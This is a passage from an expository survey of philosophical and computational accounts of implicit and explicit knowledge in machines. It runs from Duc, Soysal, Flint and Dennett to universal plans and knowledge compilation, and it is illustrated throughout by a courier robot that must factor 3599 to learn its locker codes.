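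A security requirement can combine both kinds of knowledge. In Pucella's example, one of the honest parties must implicitly know that the adversary does not explicitly know the secret. The honest party's knowledge is implicit because the protocol provides this guarantee whether or not that party can prove it, while the adversary's is explicit because the adversary can do harm only with a secret it can extract.

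Pucella's axioms for specific rules cannot prove negative claims about X such as this one, so the analyst has to check directly that no derivation exists. The check is feasible because the three rules above form a local system. It shows only that an adversary limited to these rules will fail, and doesn't cover an adversary that can factor the number behind a key.

The claim that the adversary implicitly possesses m also depends on how the model represents an intercepted ciphertext. Pucella uses an expression that includes the ciphertext's contents, so ciphertexts with different contents always count as different observations. This suits common public-key systems, in which the ciphertext and the public key together determine the message, so an interceptor with enough computing power could recover it. It does not suit a one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key that is as long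 as the message and never reused. The same ciphertext could then contain any message of that length, so an interceptor would not know the contents even implicitly, no matter how much computing power they had.

### Knowledge with a deadline

In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, Ho Ngoc Duc proposed that the laws of knowledge should mention the act of reasoning. Duc thought that most theories of limited reasoners either required an agent to know every consequence of what it knew or allowed it to be unable to reason at all. Under the revised law for modus ponens, an agent that knows p and "p implies q" can know q after applying modus ponens. Before taking this step, the agent may know both premises without knowing q, but it is still rational because it is able to take the step.

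This logic could not express deadlines or describe one agent reasoning about what another would work out. Duc, in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, therefore added a time limit to knowledge. The formula K^x φ means that if asked about φ, the agent can reliably derive the answer "yes" within x units of time. If one division takes one unit, and we ignore the time for other steps, the courier robot knows the codes within 17 units but not within 10.

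An objection to earlier accounts of explicit belief motivates this notation. Duc argues that Levesque's and Konolige's explicit beliefs are strictly speaking implicit, because the agent still has to infer them before it can use them. A chess player who must move within a minute can't use a winning strategy that would take a year to compute. The objection also applies to algorithmic knowledge. A robot whose algorithm *would* answer "Yes" has no codes to enter until the algorithm has run. Halpern and colleagues can reply that the algorithm finishes within the round, but this answers the objection only if the analyst has chosen rounds short enough for the task.

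Duc calls φ explicitly known if K^0 φ is true, meaning the knowledge is available at once, and implicitly known if K^x φ is true for some number x of units of time. This implicit knowledge is narrower than Rosenschein's. For example, a robot with no factoring routine does not know the codes within any number of units of time, even though its register determines them.

*Why explicit knowledge is not enough*, a section of Duc's thesis, explains what "reliably" adds by comparing an agent to a shooter who once hit a target a kilometre away by accident. The shot was possible, but nobody would say that the shooter can repeat it. Similarly, a robot that tries divisors at random may happen to try 59 first, but it does not know the codes within one unit. To know them, it must be able to select a suitable procedure without relying on luck.

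Duc's basic logic has three principles of its own, besides propositional logic and the arithmetic of addition:

- What an agent knows within x units, it also knows within any larger number.
- If an agent can derive p in some finite time and "p implies q" in some finite time, it can derive q in some finite time.
- For every theorem there is some finite time within which the agent can derive it.

None of them requires the agent to know anything at time 0, so an agent can be a competent reasoner with nothing immediately available. They also give little information about how long a derivation will take, which Duc estimates using complexity theory. If a class of queries of length l takes f(l) steps, a machine with speed constant c should answer within c·f(l) units of time. One agent can use such an estimate to predict what another will know by a deadline.

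### Easy enough to act on

The philosopher Zeynep Soysal agrees that time matters but doubts that ordinary knowledge involves a specific time limit. In *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, Soysal (2024) assumes that knowing whether something is the case means being able to make one's actions depend on it. In one example, Ola knows that her school has 6,299 students and can order the right number of uniforms. The number is prime, but she can't act on that fact because she can't work out the answer when asked. Ola has also never thought about the number 38,624, yet she can say at once that it is not prime, because it is even. Soysal holds that Ola knew this before anyone asked, since she could always have used the information to guide her actions.

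On this account, an agent believes φ exactly when its algorithm would answer "Yes" within a short time threshold, and it knows φ when that answer is also correct. The threshold is normally a few seconds and varies with the context, so there will be borderline cases. A courier robot with an ordinary processor could do seventeen divisions in far less than a second, so it would count as knowing the codes as soon as it had scanned the label. If the label had 600 digits, the same algorithm would take too long, and the robot would not count as knowing them.

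Soysal objects to the framework of Halpern and colleagues on two grounds. First, it sets no limit on resources, so a baseball player who would need three hours of calculation to predict where a ball will land counts as already knowing where it will land. (Their remark about rounds addresses this only in outline.) Second, it ties knowledge to answering questions, but an experienced outfielder runs to the right spot without being able to say where it is, and some strong chess players choose good moves they could not justify. Soysal therefore lets "Yes" stand for any behaviour that would tend to satisfy the agent's desires if φ were true. This would handle the robot that recognises the codes only when a query contains them, because the test at the locker would be which keys it presses.

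When knowing something requires confirming it within a time limit, an agent can know p and know q without knowing "p and q". Confirming each may take almost all the allowed time, leaving too little to confirm both. Soysal regards this as the right result. For instance, a timed quiz might allow enough time to answer either of two questions but not both.

Soysal's condition for knowledge is weaker than soundness because it requires only that the particular answer be correct. A robot that said "Yes" to "the codes are 59 and 61" at every pair of lockers would count as knowing the codes at the one pair where that was true. Soysal presents correctness as a minimum and suggests ways to strengthen the condition, such as requiring the same algorithm to be right about φ in similar situations. That requirement would exclude this robot and bring the account closer to that of Halpern and colleagues, whose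 soundness condition covers every possible situation.

### Which model for which ignorance

Halpern and Pucella argue that the choice of model should depend on why the agent fails to know something. Awareness models suit an agent who lacks a concept altogether, such as a general who has never imagined a certain outcome of a war. If the agent has the concepts but can't do the computation, algorithmic knowledge is the natural choice, provided that the analyst knows the algorithm. Often the analyst doesn't know it. Suppose Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, but has no idea what method Eve uses and cares only whether it worked. Alice can't specify Eve's algorithm, so Halpern and Pucella recommend an awareness model here, or a bare list of what Eve knows.

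Someone who does not know whether a large number is prime seems to consider two possibilities, but one of them is mathematically false and so is not a possible world. Models with *impossible worlds*, where sentences need not obey the laws of logic or arithmetic, can include both. It is difficult to decide which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting with every combination of answers to the questions at issue and removing those that fail a simple test. Giving the test more resources removes more worlds.

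For example, the robot with ten divisions can rule out the primes up to 29 as the smaller code. That code cannot exceed the square root of 3599, just under 60, so seven candidates remain: 31, 37, 41, 43, 47, 53 and 59. In six of the seven corresponding worlds, the label shows a number that is not the product of the codes. The robot's divisions so far don't determine which six, and each further division removes one candidate.

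Ordinary probability theory does not allow the robot to spread its confidence over the seven candidates, though that would be natural. The theory gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability, so "59 is a factor of 3599" has probability 1 from the start. Awareness models have the same restriction. Impossible worlds remove it, but Halpern and Pucella show that the probabilities of φ and "not φ" can then add up to more or less than 1. They also show that the axioms for the most permissive models require little more than that each probability lie between 0 and 1.

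*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, offers a more disciplined graded counterpart to algorithmic knowledge. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. Each probability is treated as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices must prevent any trading strategy computable in polynomial time from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. As a result, the probabilities become consistent in the limit, and the algorithm learns to give high probability to theorems that follow an easily computed pattern, often long before it can prove them. These guarantees concern the long run, so they do not determine how confident a robot should be in 59 after ten divisions.

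## When does information in a machine's state count as knowledge the machine has?

Flint (2021), in a series of essays on what it means, physically, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system, gives an example that tests whether correlation is enough for knowledge. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and records the object's position in memory. Light from the object also reaches the computer's metal case, where each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time this leaves a trace in the case that depends on where the object is. If correlation is enough for knowledge, the case knows where the object is, just as the computer does.

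Flint measures correlation by *mutual information*. Let H(X) be the entropy of X, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify X's state. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

which is the number of questions about Y that we save by knowing X. Suppose a pair of lockers is equally likely to have any of 1,024 pairs of codes, so that identifying the pair takes ten questions. A register holding the number on the label saves all ten. So do two registers holding the codes themselves. The measure therefore gives the courier robot that cannot factor the same score as a robot that has already done the factoring.

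Any object's mutual information with itself equals its entropy, the highest value possible, so even a rock counts as a perfect map of itself. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a diagram of its own processor gains nothing by this measure, because it already had perfect information about itself. One reader of the essay suggested looking at a part of the computer instead. This helps, because the mutual information between the memory that holds the diagram and the rest of the machine rises as the drawing proceeds. Location-by-location analysis of circuits already works this way. But mutual information between parts is not enough for knowledge, because the two matching faces of a cracked rock have it too.

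Readers had two replies to the example of the computer's case. The first was that the case's information disappears if we measure less finely. Moving a few electrons changes the exact state of the metal but not its temperature or shape, whereas we can still read the object's position from the computer's memory when we record only ones and zeros. The second was that we don't know what else has struck the case. Let A be a bit we care about, B a random bit, and C a bit that is 1 when A and B differ and 0 otherwise. If we know B, we can recover A from C, but otherwise C gives us no information about A. Photographic film is useful because we control what else reaches it. As with background constraints, how much information the case carries depends on what the analyst takes for granted.

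Neither reply helps with the courier robot, whose register is digital and free of noise. Flint tried something close to the first reply, grouping physical states into the coarser states of a digital machine, and found that this still did not distinguish raw sensor data from a useful model built from that data.

A third reader proposed calling information *accessible* relative to a goal if having it makes the system better at achieving that goal. Flint liked this but objected that it requires a definition of a goal. For the courier robot, the designer can supply one. Suppose the robot has a delivery list that identifies each pair of lockers by its label. The robot compares the register with the list and stops at the right pair, but it still can't open the lockers. Given the background constraints, "the label reads 3599" and "the codes are 59 and 61" are true in exactly the same situations,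 so they are the same proposition. That proposition is therefore accessible to the robot for finding the lockers but not for opening them.

### Knowledge as commitment

Perhaps knowledge is whatever makes a system act effectively. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) develops this idea with a computer that has enough power to send one message to a satellite. At first, the computer would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As it collects observations and prepares to transmit, it comes to depend on the satellite being where it estimated. If somebody moved the satellite at the last moment, the message would miss. Gaining knowledge therefore makes a system less robust across all the ways the world could be, even though it helps in the actual world.

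One test for knowledge is to let a system run in one environment for a while, then "kidnap" it into a different one and compare its performance there with how it would have done if it had been there from the start. The more its performance drops, on average over many similar environments, the more knowledge it had accumulated. A go-kart that uses a camera to plan its turns will do badly if a right turn is swapped for a left turn, but one that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course will do no worse than usual. Adding a hard drive that records every sensor reading gives this second go-kart a great deal of mutual information with the track, but it still loses nothing in the swap, so by this test the recordings are not knowledge.

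The test also gives the right answer for the lockers. Suppose we replace the lockers after the robot has scanned the label, and the new codes are 53 and 67. A robot that can factor enters 59 and 61 and fails, though it would have opened the new lockers if it had scanned their label. A robot that can't factor fails either way. But the result depends on when we make the swap. A robot that scans the label again just before pressing the keys would still open the lockers after an earlier swap, and it surely knows the codes when it enters them.

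Flint rejects the definition because of a different case, in which a ship maps a coastline accurately and then sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so under this definition there was no knowledge, but anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen knowledge accumulating there.

Two readers tried to explain what the map contributes. John Wentworth suggested imagining an agent that chooses an action for every possible world but must choose the same action in any two worlds it can't tell apart. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them alike. A paper whose symbols differ according to the iron lets him treat them differently, whether or not he ever uses it. This account handles the sunken map well, but it brings back logical omniscience. A label also differs from one pair of lockers to the next, so in Wentworth's model a robot that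 has scanned it is free to choose the right keys. Charlie Steiner suggested that we expect maps to be legible to somebody nearby. By that standard, a note reading "59 and 61" is knowledge almost anywhere, while one reading "3599" is knowledge only among readers who can factor. We can't apply the standard without knowing who the readers might be as well as what is on the paper.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

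Philosophers of mind had already asked what makes a representation explicit, and in 1983 Daniel Dennett distinguished three cases. Information is *explicit* in a system if some physical object in the right place has that information as its meaning and the system has a mechanism for reading it. It is *implicit* if it follows logically from what is explicit. It is *tacit* if it is built into the way the system works. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) illustrates the last case with Dennett's pocket calculator. The calculator outputs 4 for "2 + 2" without looking up any rule, because engineers designed its circuits to behave as the rules of arithmetic require.

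The courier robot with 3599 in its register fails all three tests for the codes, 59 and 61. It explicitly represents the number on the label, but no object it reads means 59 or 61. The number implies nothing about the codes without the rule about labels, which the robot doesn't store. Nothing about how the robot is built makes it tend to produce the codes. Dennett's "implicit" is thus much narrower than implicit knowledge, and closer to Levesque's implicit belief. It would cover the codes only if the robot also stored the rule about labels and the axioms of arithmetic.

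Dennett had another term, *potentially explicit*, for what a system can actually work out. A commentator pointed out that in the programming language Prolog, neither the implicit nor the potentially explicit contains all of the other. Prolog follows one line of reasoning to its end before it tries the next, so it may search forever and miss a consequence of its stored sentences. It also calls built-in arithmetic routines, which return results that the stored sentences don't imply. A courier robot with the rule about labels and a division circuit, but no axioms, could find the codes in this way.

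The same commentator doubted that tacit representation counts as representation. A paper aeroplane flies as the laws of aerodynamics require without containing a representation of them, and a calculator's circuits may be no different. Spitzer replies with a definition from the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Engineers gave the calculator's circuits their function. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because nobody gave it that function. The reply works better for function than for information. Under the strict definition, every state carries all the information in arithmetic, so the calculator's circuits carry no more of it than the aeroplane's wings do. Spitzer relies on an everyday sense of "information", which leaves the term vague.

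### Getting the queen out early

Dennett also reported a chess-program designer's remark about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program stated such an aim. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks how the system could contain this information without a symbol that expresses it, and finds several answers.

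A program's information might be implicit in the order in which it does things. Suppose a program for finding electrical faults checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it is checking capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if no memory cell records this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. If its designer tuned the scoring for the middle of the game, where aggressive moves are worth more, few moves early in the game will score well, and the program will keep reaching the queen too soon. Cummins calls such information *control-implicit*. It fits the situated-automata approach easily, since the record of which instruction comes next is a location like any other.

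The information might instead lie partly in the surroundings. Cummins could direct a visitor to his house with "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". These directions don't state where the house is, and nobody could deduce its location from them without following them on the ground or on a detailed map. They still carry information about the location, since a visitor who ended up at the bus depot could fairly complain that the information was wrong. Similarly, the chess program's queen might come out because good opponents always exploit the program's tactics for controlling the centre. The opponents' replies are the equivalent of the streets. A courier robot could also open a locker with the code 59 by following the instruction "press the two worn keys, in both orders", even if no part of the robot corresponded to 59.

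A chess program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the machine therefore believes it should do so. It executes the rule, much as a rubber band executes "if pulled, stretch". By contrast, the machine does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them and reasons from it. Cummins holds that something counts as knowledge or belief only if the machine represents it, can use it as a premise in reasoning and can assess it against evidence. The program file on the disk doesn't meet this condition, because it is data for the interpreter, the separate program that runs the chess program, and not for the chess program itself.

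The distinction also applies to experts. A novice whose toaster won't start may recall that unplugged appliances don't start and infer that the plug needs checking. An expert just checks the plug. Cummins thinks AI researchers were wrong to say that the two had the same knowledge in different forms, because the expert knows what to do and the novice has to work it out. If the expert's rule becomes part of the program instead of an entry in memory, it stops being knowledge.

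Cummins's condition counts against compiled machines such as Rosenschein's. The circuit that tracked wet ground had a bit for "the ground is wet", but its designer's rule that rain makes the ground wet survived only as an OR gate. Cummins would say that the machine executes this rule but doesn't know it, and I see no reason for a designer to object, since the designer never needed the machine to reason about rain. His condition is less convincing for a robot that keeps 59 and 61 in two registers and uses them only to press keys, because the robot has what it needs to act even though the registers never serve as premises for anything else.

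### Presence or access

For the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, information is explicit when a distinct physical symbol encodes it by its form. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argues that explicitness depends on how quickly a system can use the information, not on its form. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but the phrase is less explicit because a reader has to compute the root. The phrase would be explicit for somebody who had memorised the powers of 5. Kirsh counts information as fully explicit when a system can access it in *constant time*, meaning that the time needed doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

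Reading 59 from a register meets this standard, but trying one prime after another doesn't, because the maximum number of divisions grows with the label, from 25 for a four-digit label to 168 for a six-digit one. An analyst who considers only four-digit labels, however, could call 25 divisions a constant. Every computation that a finite machine completes on a finite range of inputs has an upper limit on its number of steps, so the standard is meaningful only if somebody specifies what is allowed to grow.

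Robert Hadley objected that requiring constant time is far too strict, because it excludes virtually every sentence of natural language. People generally need longer to understand longer sentences, and some short ones are hard too. For example, "Police police police police police" is grammatical, and means that police whom other police supervise also supervise police. If sentences aren't explicit, the term no longer covers the cases it was meant for, including the stored sentence "the codes are 59 and 61". Kirsh can answer that explicitness comes in degrees and that sentences are fairly explicit. This seems right to me for engineering purposes, but it gives up the sharp distinction that constant time was supposed to provide.

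Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, thinks that Kirsh and others who define explicitness by access are describing what a system knows, not what it represents. The early stages of human vision produce detailed representations that never become available to the rest of the mind, and a definition based on ease of access would wrongly exclude them. It would also count information that the system could retrieve but isn't using. On Steiner's definition, a system explicitly represents p at a given time if it contains a distinct structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying p. The structure need not be a symbol or occupy its own patch of tissue, and representations may share neurons as long as they can still be told apart. A neural network connection that stores many facts at once therefore represents none of them explicitly, although it may still affect what the network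 does.

The definitions disagree about robots that differ only slightly.

| What the robot has | Explicit for Dennett? | Explicit for Kirsh? | Explicit for Steiner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3599, with no way to factor it | no | no | no |
| 3599, and a table that gives the codes for each label | not until it looks them up | yes | not until it looks them up |
| 59 and 61, in registers that control the keypad | yes | yes | yes |
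| 59 and 61, in a log that no routine reads | no | no | yes |

Kirsh's answers are the most useful here for a designer, because they match what the robot can do at the door. Steiner would agree that the robot with the unread log doesn't know the codes. His definition is more useful to someone examining a machine from outside to find out what it has recorded, since an engineer could read the log even though the robot can't.

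### How can information be wrong?

Information in Dretske's sense is never false, and neither is the information in a situated automaton, because a state carries the information that p only if p is true whenever the state occurs. Cummins sees much merit in this usage but abandons it, because a chess program that resorts to its queen is in effect assuming that no other move will work, and that assumption is often false. Engineers also need to be able to say that a register's contents are wrong.

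Suppose the scanner occasionally reads 3551 as 3599. If the background constraints rule this out, the theory doesn't apply to misreadings. If they allow it, the number 3599 carries only the information that the codes are either 59 and 61 or 53 and 67. That information is true even when the scanner makes a mistake, so the register never contains a falsehood, but allowing for misreadings makes it less informative even when the scanner works.

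A state's function can explain how it misrepresents the world. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, and a register that holds the wrong number still has the function of holding the number on the label. On Dretske's account, as Spitzer presents it, a state can get the function of carrying certain information from design, learning or natural selection, and it misrepresents the world when it fails to carry that information. Rosenschein's design method already allowed for this, because a clerk who typed the wrong age could make a register's stipulated meaning false.

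Functions also separate propositions that the strict definition doesn't distinguish. If a printer mistakenly puts the label 3599 on lockers whose codes are 53 and 67, a register whose function is to record labels is correct, while one whose function is to record codes is wrong. The courier robot's designers gave it a delivery list and no factoring routine, so they presumably intended the register to record labels. On this account, the register doesn't represent the codes, and the computer's case doesn't represent the object's position.

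One drawback of this account is that representation depends on history. Two physically identical robots could differ in what they represent if engineers built one for a purpose and the other came together by accident. Nobody has assigned a purpose to each internal state of a trained neural network, so the functions would have to come from the training, and researchers who test such networks for beliefs have to argue for these functions case by case. A state can also have a function without ever being used, as in the example of the unread log.

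Seel defines error as a wrong guess made when the possible histories disagree, a definition that doesn't involve functions. It covers a robot that has never seen the label and presses keys at random, but not one that has scanned the label, divides incorrectly and presses the wrong keys, because every history compatible with that robot's information already agrees on the codes.

### Access for what?

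Seel would probably not think any of these criteria are needed, since logical omniscience has no effect on how his reactive systems perform. He anticipates the objection that this is fine for "dumb beasts" but that the problem was always about people. He largely agrees, and expects the solution to come from formal theories of how human communities create things like mathematics, rather than from a better logic. The courier robot fits neither half of this answer, because its performance at the keypad depends on arithmetic and it belongs to no community of mathematicians.

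The philosopher Robert Stalnaker keeps the possible-worlds account of information and uses a separate notion, access, for what a system can do with that information. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses his example of a machine that receives two whole numbers. Component A computes whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together their outputs determine whether the sum is odd or even, but if nothing connects them, the machine can't make any decision that depends on this. Stalnaker then adds component C, a gate that compares the two outputs. C's output depends on whether the sum is odd or even, so the machine now has access to information that it already carried.

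Access in this sense does not depend on storage. Stalnaker argues that the line between stored and inferred beliefs is unclear, since finding a stored item also takes work. Suppose one robot keeps the codes for a million labels in an unsorted list, and another stores no codes but can divide. The first robot needs about half a million comparisons on average to find a code, while the second needs seventeen divisions to compute the code for label 3599. It would be strange to credit only the first robot with knowing the codes just because it has them in memory. Lorini's logic starts from a set of stored sentences and assumes that they are all equally available.

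A person or machine can also have access to information for one purpose but not for another. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give the example of a crossword clue that asks for an English word ending in "MT". Many people who are stuck on the clue would immediately say yes if someone asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a person's beliefs with a table that lists the information available for each kind of task. This develops Stalnaker's idea that beliefs are *fragmented*, or divided into separate bodies that guide action in different circumstances. The table for the courier robot that can find its lockers but not open them would have two rows, one for each task.

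Within each row, however, the agent is still logically omniscient. Suppose a student can see that sentence 1 implies sentence 2, and that sentence 2 implies sentence 3, but misses that sentence 1 implies sentence 3. If both steps are available for the same task, then both hold in every possible world in that row, and so does the step from 1 to 3. Soysal regards it as ad hoc to say that the student loses sight of one step while considering the other, because a chess player doesn't stop knowing the rules or the position while looking for a winning move.

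A machine much like Stalnaker's behaves more realistically. Two components each receive a sentence, and a third examines their joint state and reports whether the first sentence implies the second. If the third component can detect only single-step implications, it will report that 1 implies 2 and that 2 implies 3, but not that 1 implies 3. No division of the machine's beliefs explains this gap. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers these processing limits as an alternative to fragmentation, though not yet as a complete solution to logical omniscience. The explanation is similar to Konolige's incomplete rules, but it doesn't require the machine to store sentences.

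Schwarz reaches a similar diagnosis in *Logical omniscience* by considering everyday failures. A weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the danger one reply at a time without telling the player anything new, so the player had the information but lacked access to it. Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds help, because it is hard to say which impossible situation the player could plausibly have had in mind. The player hardly thought that the opponent's bishop couldn't move. This objection is weaker for the robot that has tried ten primes, because six of its seven remaining candidates each correspond to a specific impossible situation. Fragmentation seems more promising to Schwarz but still crude, since people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight.

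Schwarz thinks that an agent generally has to retrieve information in the format a task requires from a store that holds it in many other formats. In his view, this can fail because the store is badly indexed or because the conversion is too hard. For the courier robot, the hard conversion is from a product to its factors. Schwarz is not sure that any simple model could describe such failures without the details of how a particular agent works.

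## What does it cost to make implicit knowledge usable?

When a machine's state carries information in a form that is hard to use, either the machine or its designer has to convert it. The machine can convert the information whenever it needs an answer, which takes computation. Or the designer can convert it in advance and build in the results, which takes memory or circuitry. For example, the courier robot could divide each label by one prime after another, or it could look the label up in a table of codes.

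In principle, work done in advance can always make the answer immediate. In the 1989 paper that Rosenschein and Kaelbling reprinted, Rosenschein remarked that a circuit of depth two can compute any Boolean function (one that takes bits and returns a bit). The first layer has an AND gate for each input pattern that should produce a 1, and an OR gate in the second layer combines their outputs. Any translation from one location's code to another's therefore takes constant time, but Rosenschein called this "merely academic" where the number of gates grows exponentially.

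Suppose 40 lockers each have a sensor, and one location in the machine should hold a 1 when an odd number of them are full. Changing any single sensor changes the answer, so in a two-layer circuit each AND gate has to read all 40 sensors and outputs 1 for only one pattern. The first layer then needs 2^39 gates, or about 550 billion. With six layers, 39 gates are enough, each of which outputs 1 if its two input bits differ. If the courier robot's labels have 600 digits, a two-layer circuit would have to provide for more than 10^590 different labels, and no known deeper circuit is small enough to build.

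### A response for every situation

Schoppers's universal plans are the extreme case of working out actions in advance, since they specify an action for every situation. Ginsberg argued against them in *Universal Planning* (1989) by comparing the number of possible plans with the number of circuits that could store them.

1. Let the robot have n sensors that give one bit each. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. The plan must then cover 2^n situations.
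2. If the robot has a actuators, each on or off, there are 2^a possible responses to each situation and (2^a)^(2^n) possible plans.
3. A gate with two inputs can be of 16 types, because it outputs 0 or 1 for each of four input combinations. A circuit of g gates has 2g + a connections to make, two for each gate and one for each actuator, and each connection can come from any of g + n signals. So there are at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits.
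4. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g must be on the order of 2^n.

Adding a sensor squares the number of possible plans, while adding a gate increases the number of possible circuits far less, so each extra sensor roughly doubles the size of the circuit that a typical plan needs. With a single actuator, the formulas give about 20 million gates for 30 sensors and more than 10^87 for 300. Ginsberg adds that approximate plans don't, in general, need smaller circuits, since the single-actuator figures already apply to a circuit that decides only whether to act.

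Ginsberg's example is a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The plan needs an action for every arrangement of the blocks, and there are more than 9! (362,880) of them. Nils Nilsson had found a compact plan for this task, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg found it unsurprising that a plan could be small when the sensors did most of the computation. For the same reason, he largely exempted Rosenschein and Kaelbling from his criticism, because they allow planning inside the perception component.

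Ginsberg did not deny that designers can prepare a robot for all reasonably likely situations, but he concluded that a robot that must also handle less likely ones has to do some inference at run time.

### Forty-five blocks and 152 gates

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies only to *arbitrary* functions. If it applied to all functions, it would rule out business data processing as well as vision, which would need computation exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. Most conceivable inputs never occur, and many of those that do need the same treatment.

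To show this, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies a stack of lettered blocks. Forty-five blocks can be arranged in 45!, or about 10^56, ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. Its central circuit has 152 gates. The circuit receives information about the scene only through a few *visual markers*, pointers that a separate visual system moves on command. The visual system reports whether a marker is on a block, on the table or in empty space, what letter the block has, and whether two markers coincide.

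Blockhead first puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and then jumps it rightwards until there is nothing further to the right. The marker is now at the bottom of the stack to copy. Blockhead then finds another block with the same letter, moves whatever is on top of that block to the table one block at a time, and puts the block in place. It moves the first marker up one block and repeats these steps. The circuit doesn't need to distinguish the 10^56 arrangements, because it doesn't matter which blocks are on top of the one it has to move.

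The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which in Chapman's program read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of working them out from an image. Ginsberg's complaint about Nilsson's sensors therefore partly applies here too, although Chapman's markers, unlike those single-task sensors, are useful for many tasks. Blockhead also takes many steps, looking again after each one and using the positions of its markers as memory, rather than selecting its whole course of action from a single set of readings. Its circuit is small partly because it does so much of the work at run time. This is consistent with Ginsberg's conclusion, except that the work is looking rather than planning.

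Chapman's reply shows that a task with a huge number of situations may have a small circuit, but not that structure guarantees one. Factoring has plenty of structure, since it reverses multiplication, but nobody knows a small circuit for it.

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described a universal plan as a store of ready-made reactions to classes of situations, which saves time but uses more space. He found both extremes of this trade-off undesirable but defended using more space. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, agreed that plans covering every situation are a different proposal from stores that cover some situations and mainly hold the results of earlier planning.

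### Rewriting a knowledge base once

Designers face the same choice with machines that store sentences. In *knowledge compilation*, a program rewrites a knowledge base once, in advance, so that the machine can answer many later queries quickly. The rewriting can be slow because the time it takes is spread over all the queries. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen forms the result can take, by how large each becomes and which queries it makes fast, where "fast" means in time polynomial in the size of the rewritten knowledge base.

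Take two pairs of lockers, a and b in one pair and c and d in the other, and let each letter stand for "this locker is full". A robot knows that at least one locker in each pair is full. In conjunctive normal form, its knowledge base is

(a or b) and (c or d).

In *disjunctive normal form*, which lists alternatives joined by "or", the same knowledge is

(a and c) or (a and d) or (b and c) or (b and d).

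The second form makes it easy to test whether a clause follows. To test "a or b", the robot sets both to false and crosses out every alternative that contains either one. No alternatives are left, so the clause follows. For "b or c", the alternative "a and d" is left, so the clause does not follow. Each test takes one pass through the list. No comparably fast test exists for conjunctive normal form in general, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose "yes" answers have short proofs also has a fast solution.

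But the list of alternatives doubles with each extra pair of lockers. It is also of little use for counting how many arrangements are possible. Each of the four alternatives allows 4 of the 16 arrangements, and adding these gives 16, although the correct number is 9, because the alternatives overlap. A third form avoids the problem:

(a, or else b and not a) and (c, or else d and not c).

Here the parts joined by "and" share no letters, and the options joined by "or" exclude each other, so the program can multiply across "and" and add across "or". For the first pair, "a" allows two arrangements and "b and not a" allows one, for a total of three. The two pairs together allow 3 × 3 = 9. Darwiche and Marquis call this form *deterministic decomposable negation normal form*.

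| Form | Size for 40 pairs of lockers | Fast test of whether a clause follows? | Fast counting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| conjunctive normal form | 40 clauses | not in general | not in general |
| disjunctive normal form | about 1.1 trillion alternatives | yes | not in general |
| deterministic decomposable form | 40 parts | yes | yes |
| list of all possible arrangements | about 1.2 × 10^19 arrangements | yes | yes |

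Darwiche and Marquis advise a designer to decide which queries the machine must answer and then choose the most compact form that allows fast answers. The size of a form can depend on details such as the order of its tests. An *ordered binary decision diagram* is a flow chart that tests true-or-false variables in a fixed order. Suppose one has to check whether two rows of 40 lockers match, with a variable for whether each locker is full. If it tests the first locker in each row, then the second in each row, and so on, the chart stays small. If it tests all of one row first, it needs a separate branch for each of the 2^40 possible patterns in that row.

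Compilation can also make the robot's implicit beliefs explicit in Levesque's sense. His fast test could not derive "q" from "p" and "not p, or q", because it only compares a query with one stored clause at a time. One of the forms on the map, *prime implicates*, contains every clause that follows from the knowledge base, except those that a shorter one makes redundant. In this form, the knowledge base is "p" and "q", so the test succeeds. It also succeeds for every other clause that follows, except tautologies, which a program can easily recognise. However, the number of stored clauses may grow exponentially.

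### Why no rewriting always works

Bart Selman and Henry Kautz, and separately Marco Cadoli and Francesco Donini, showed that this growth is probably unavoidable. As Darwiche and Marquis state the result, no method can rewrite every knowledge base into a form of polynomial size that entails the same clauses and makes all clause queries fast, unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. The hierarchy is a series of ever larger classes of problems that starts with P and NP. It collapses if all the classes from some level upwards are the same, which complexity theorists think is very unlikely.

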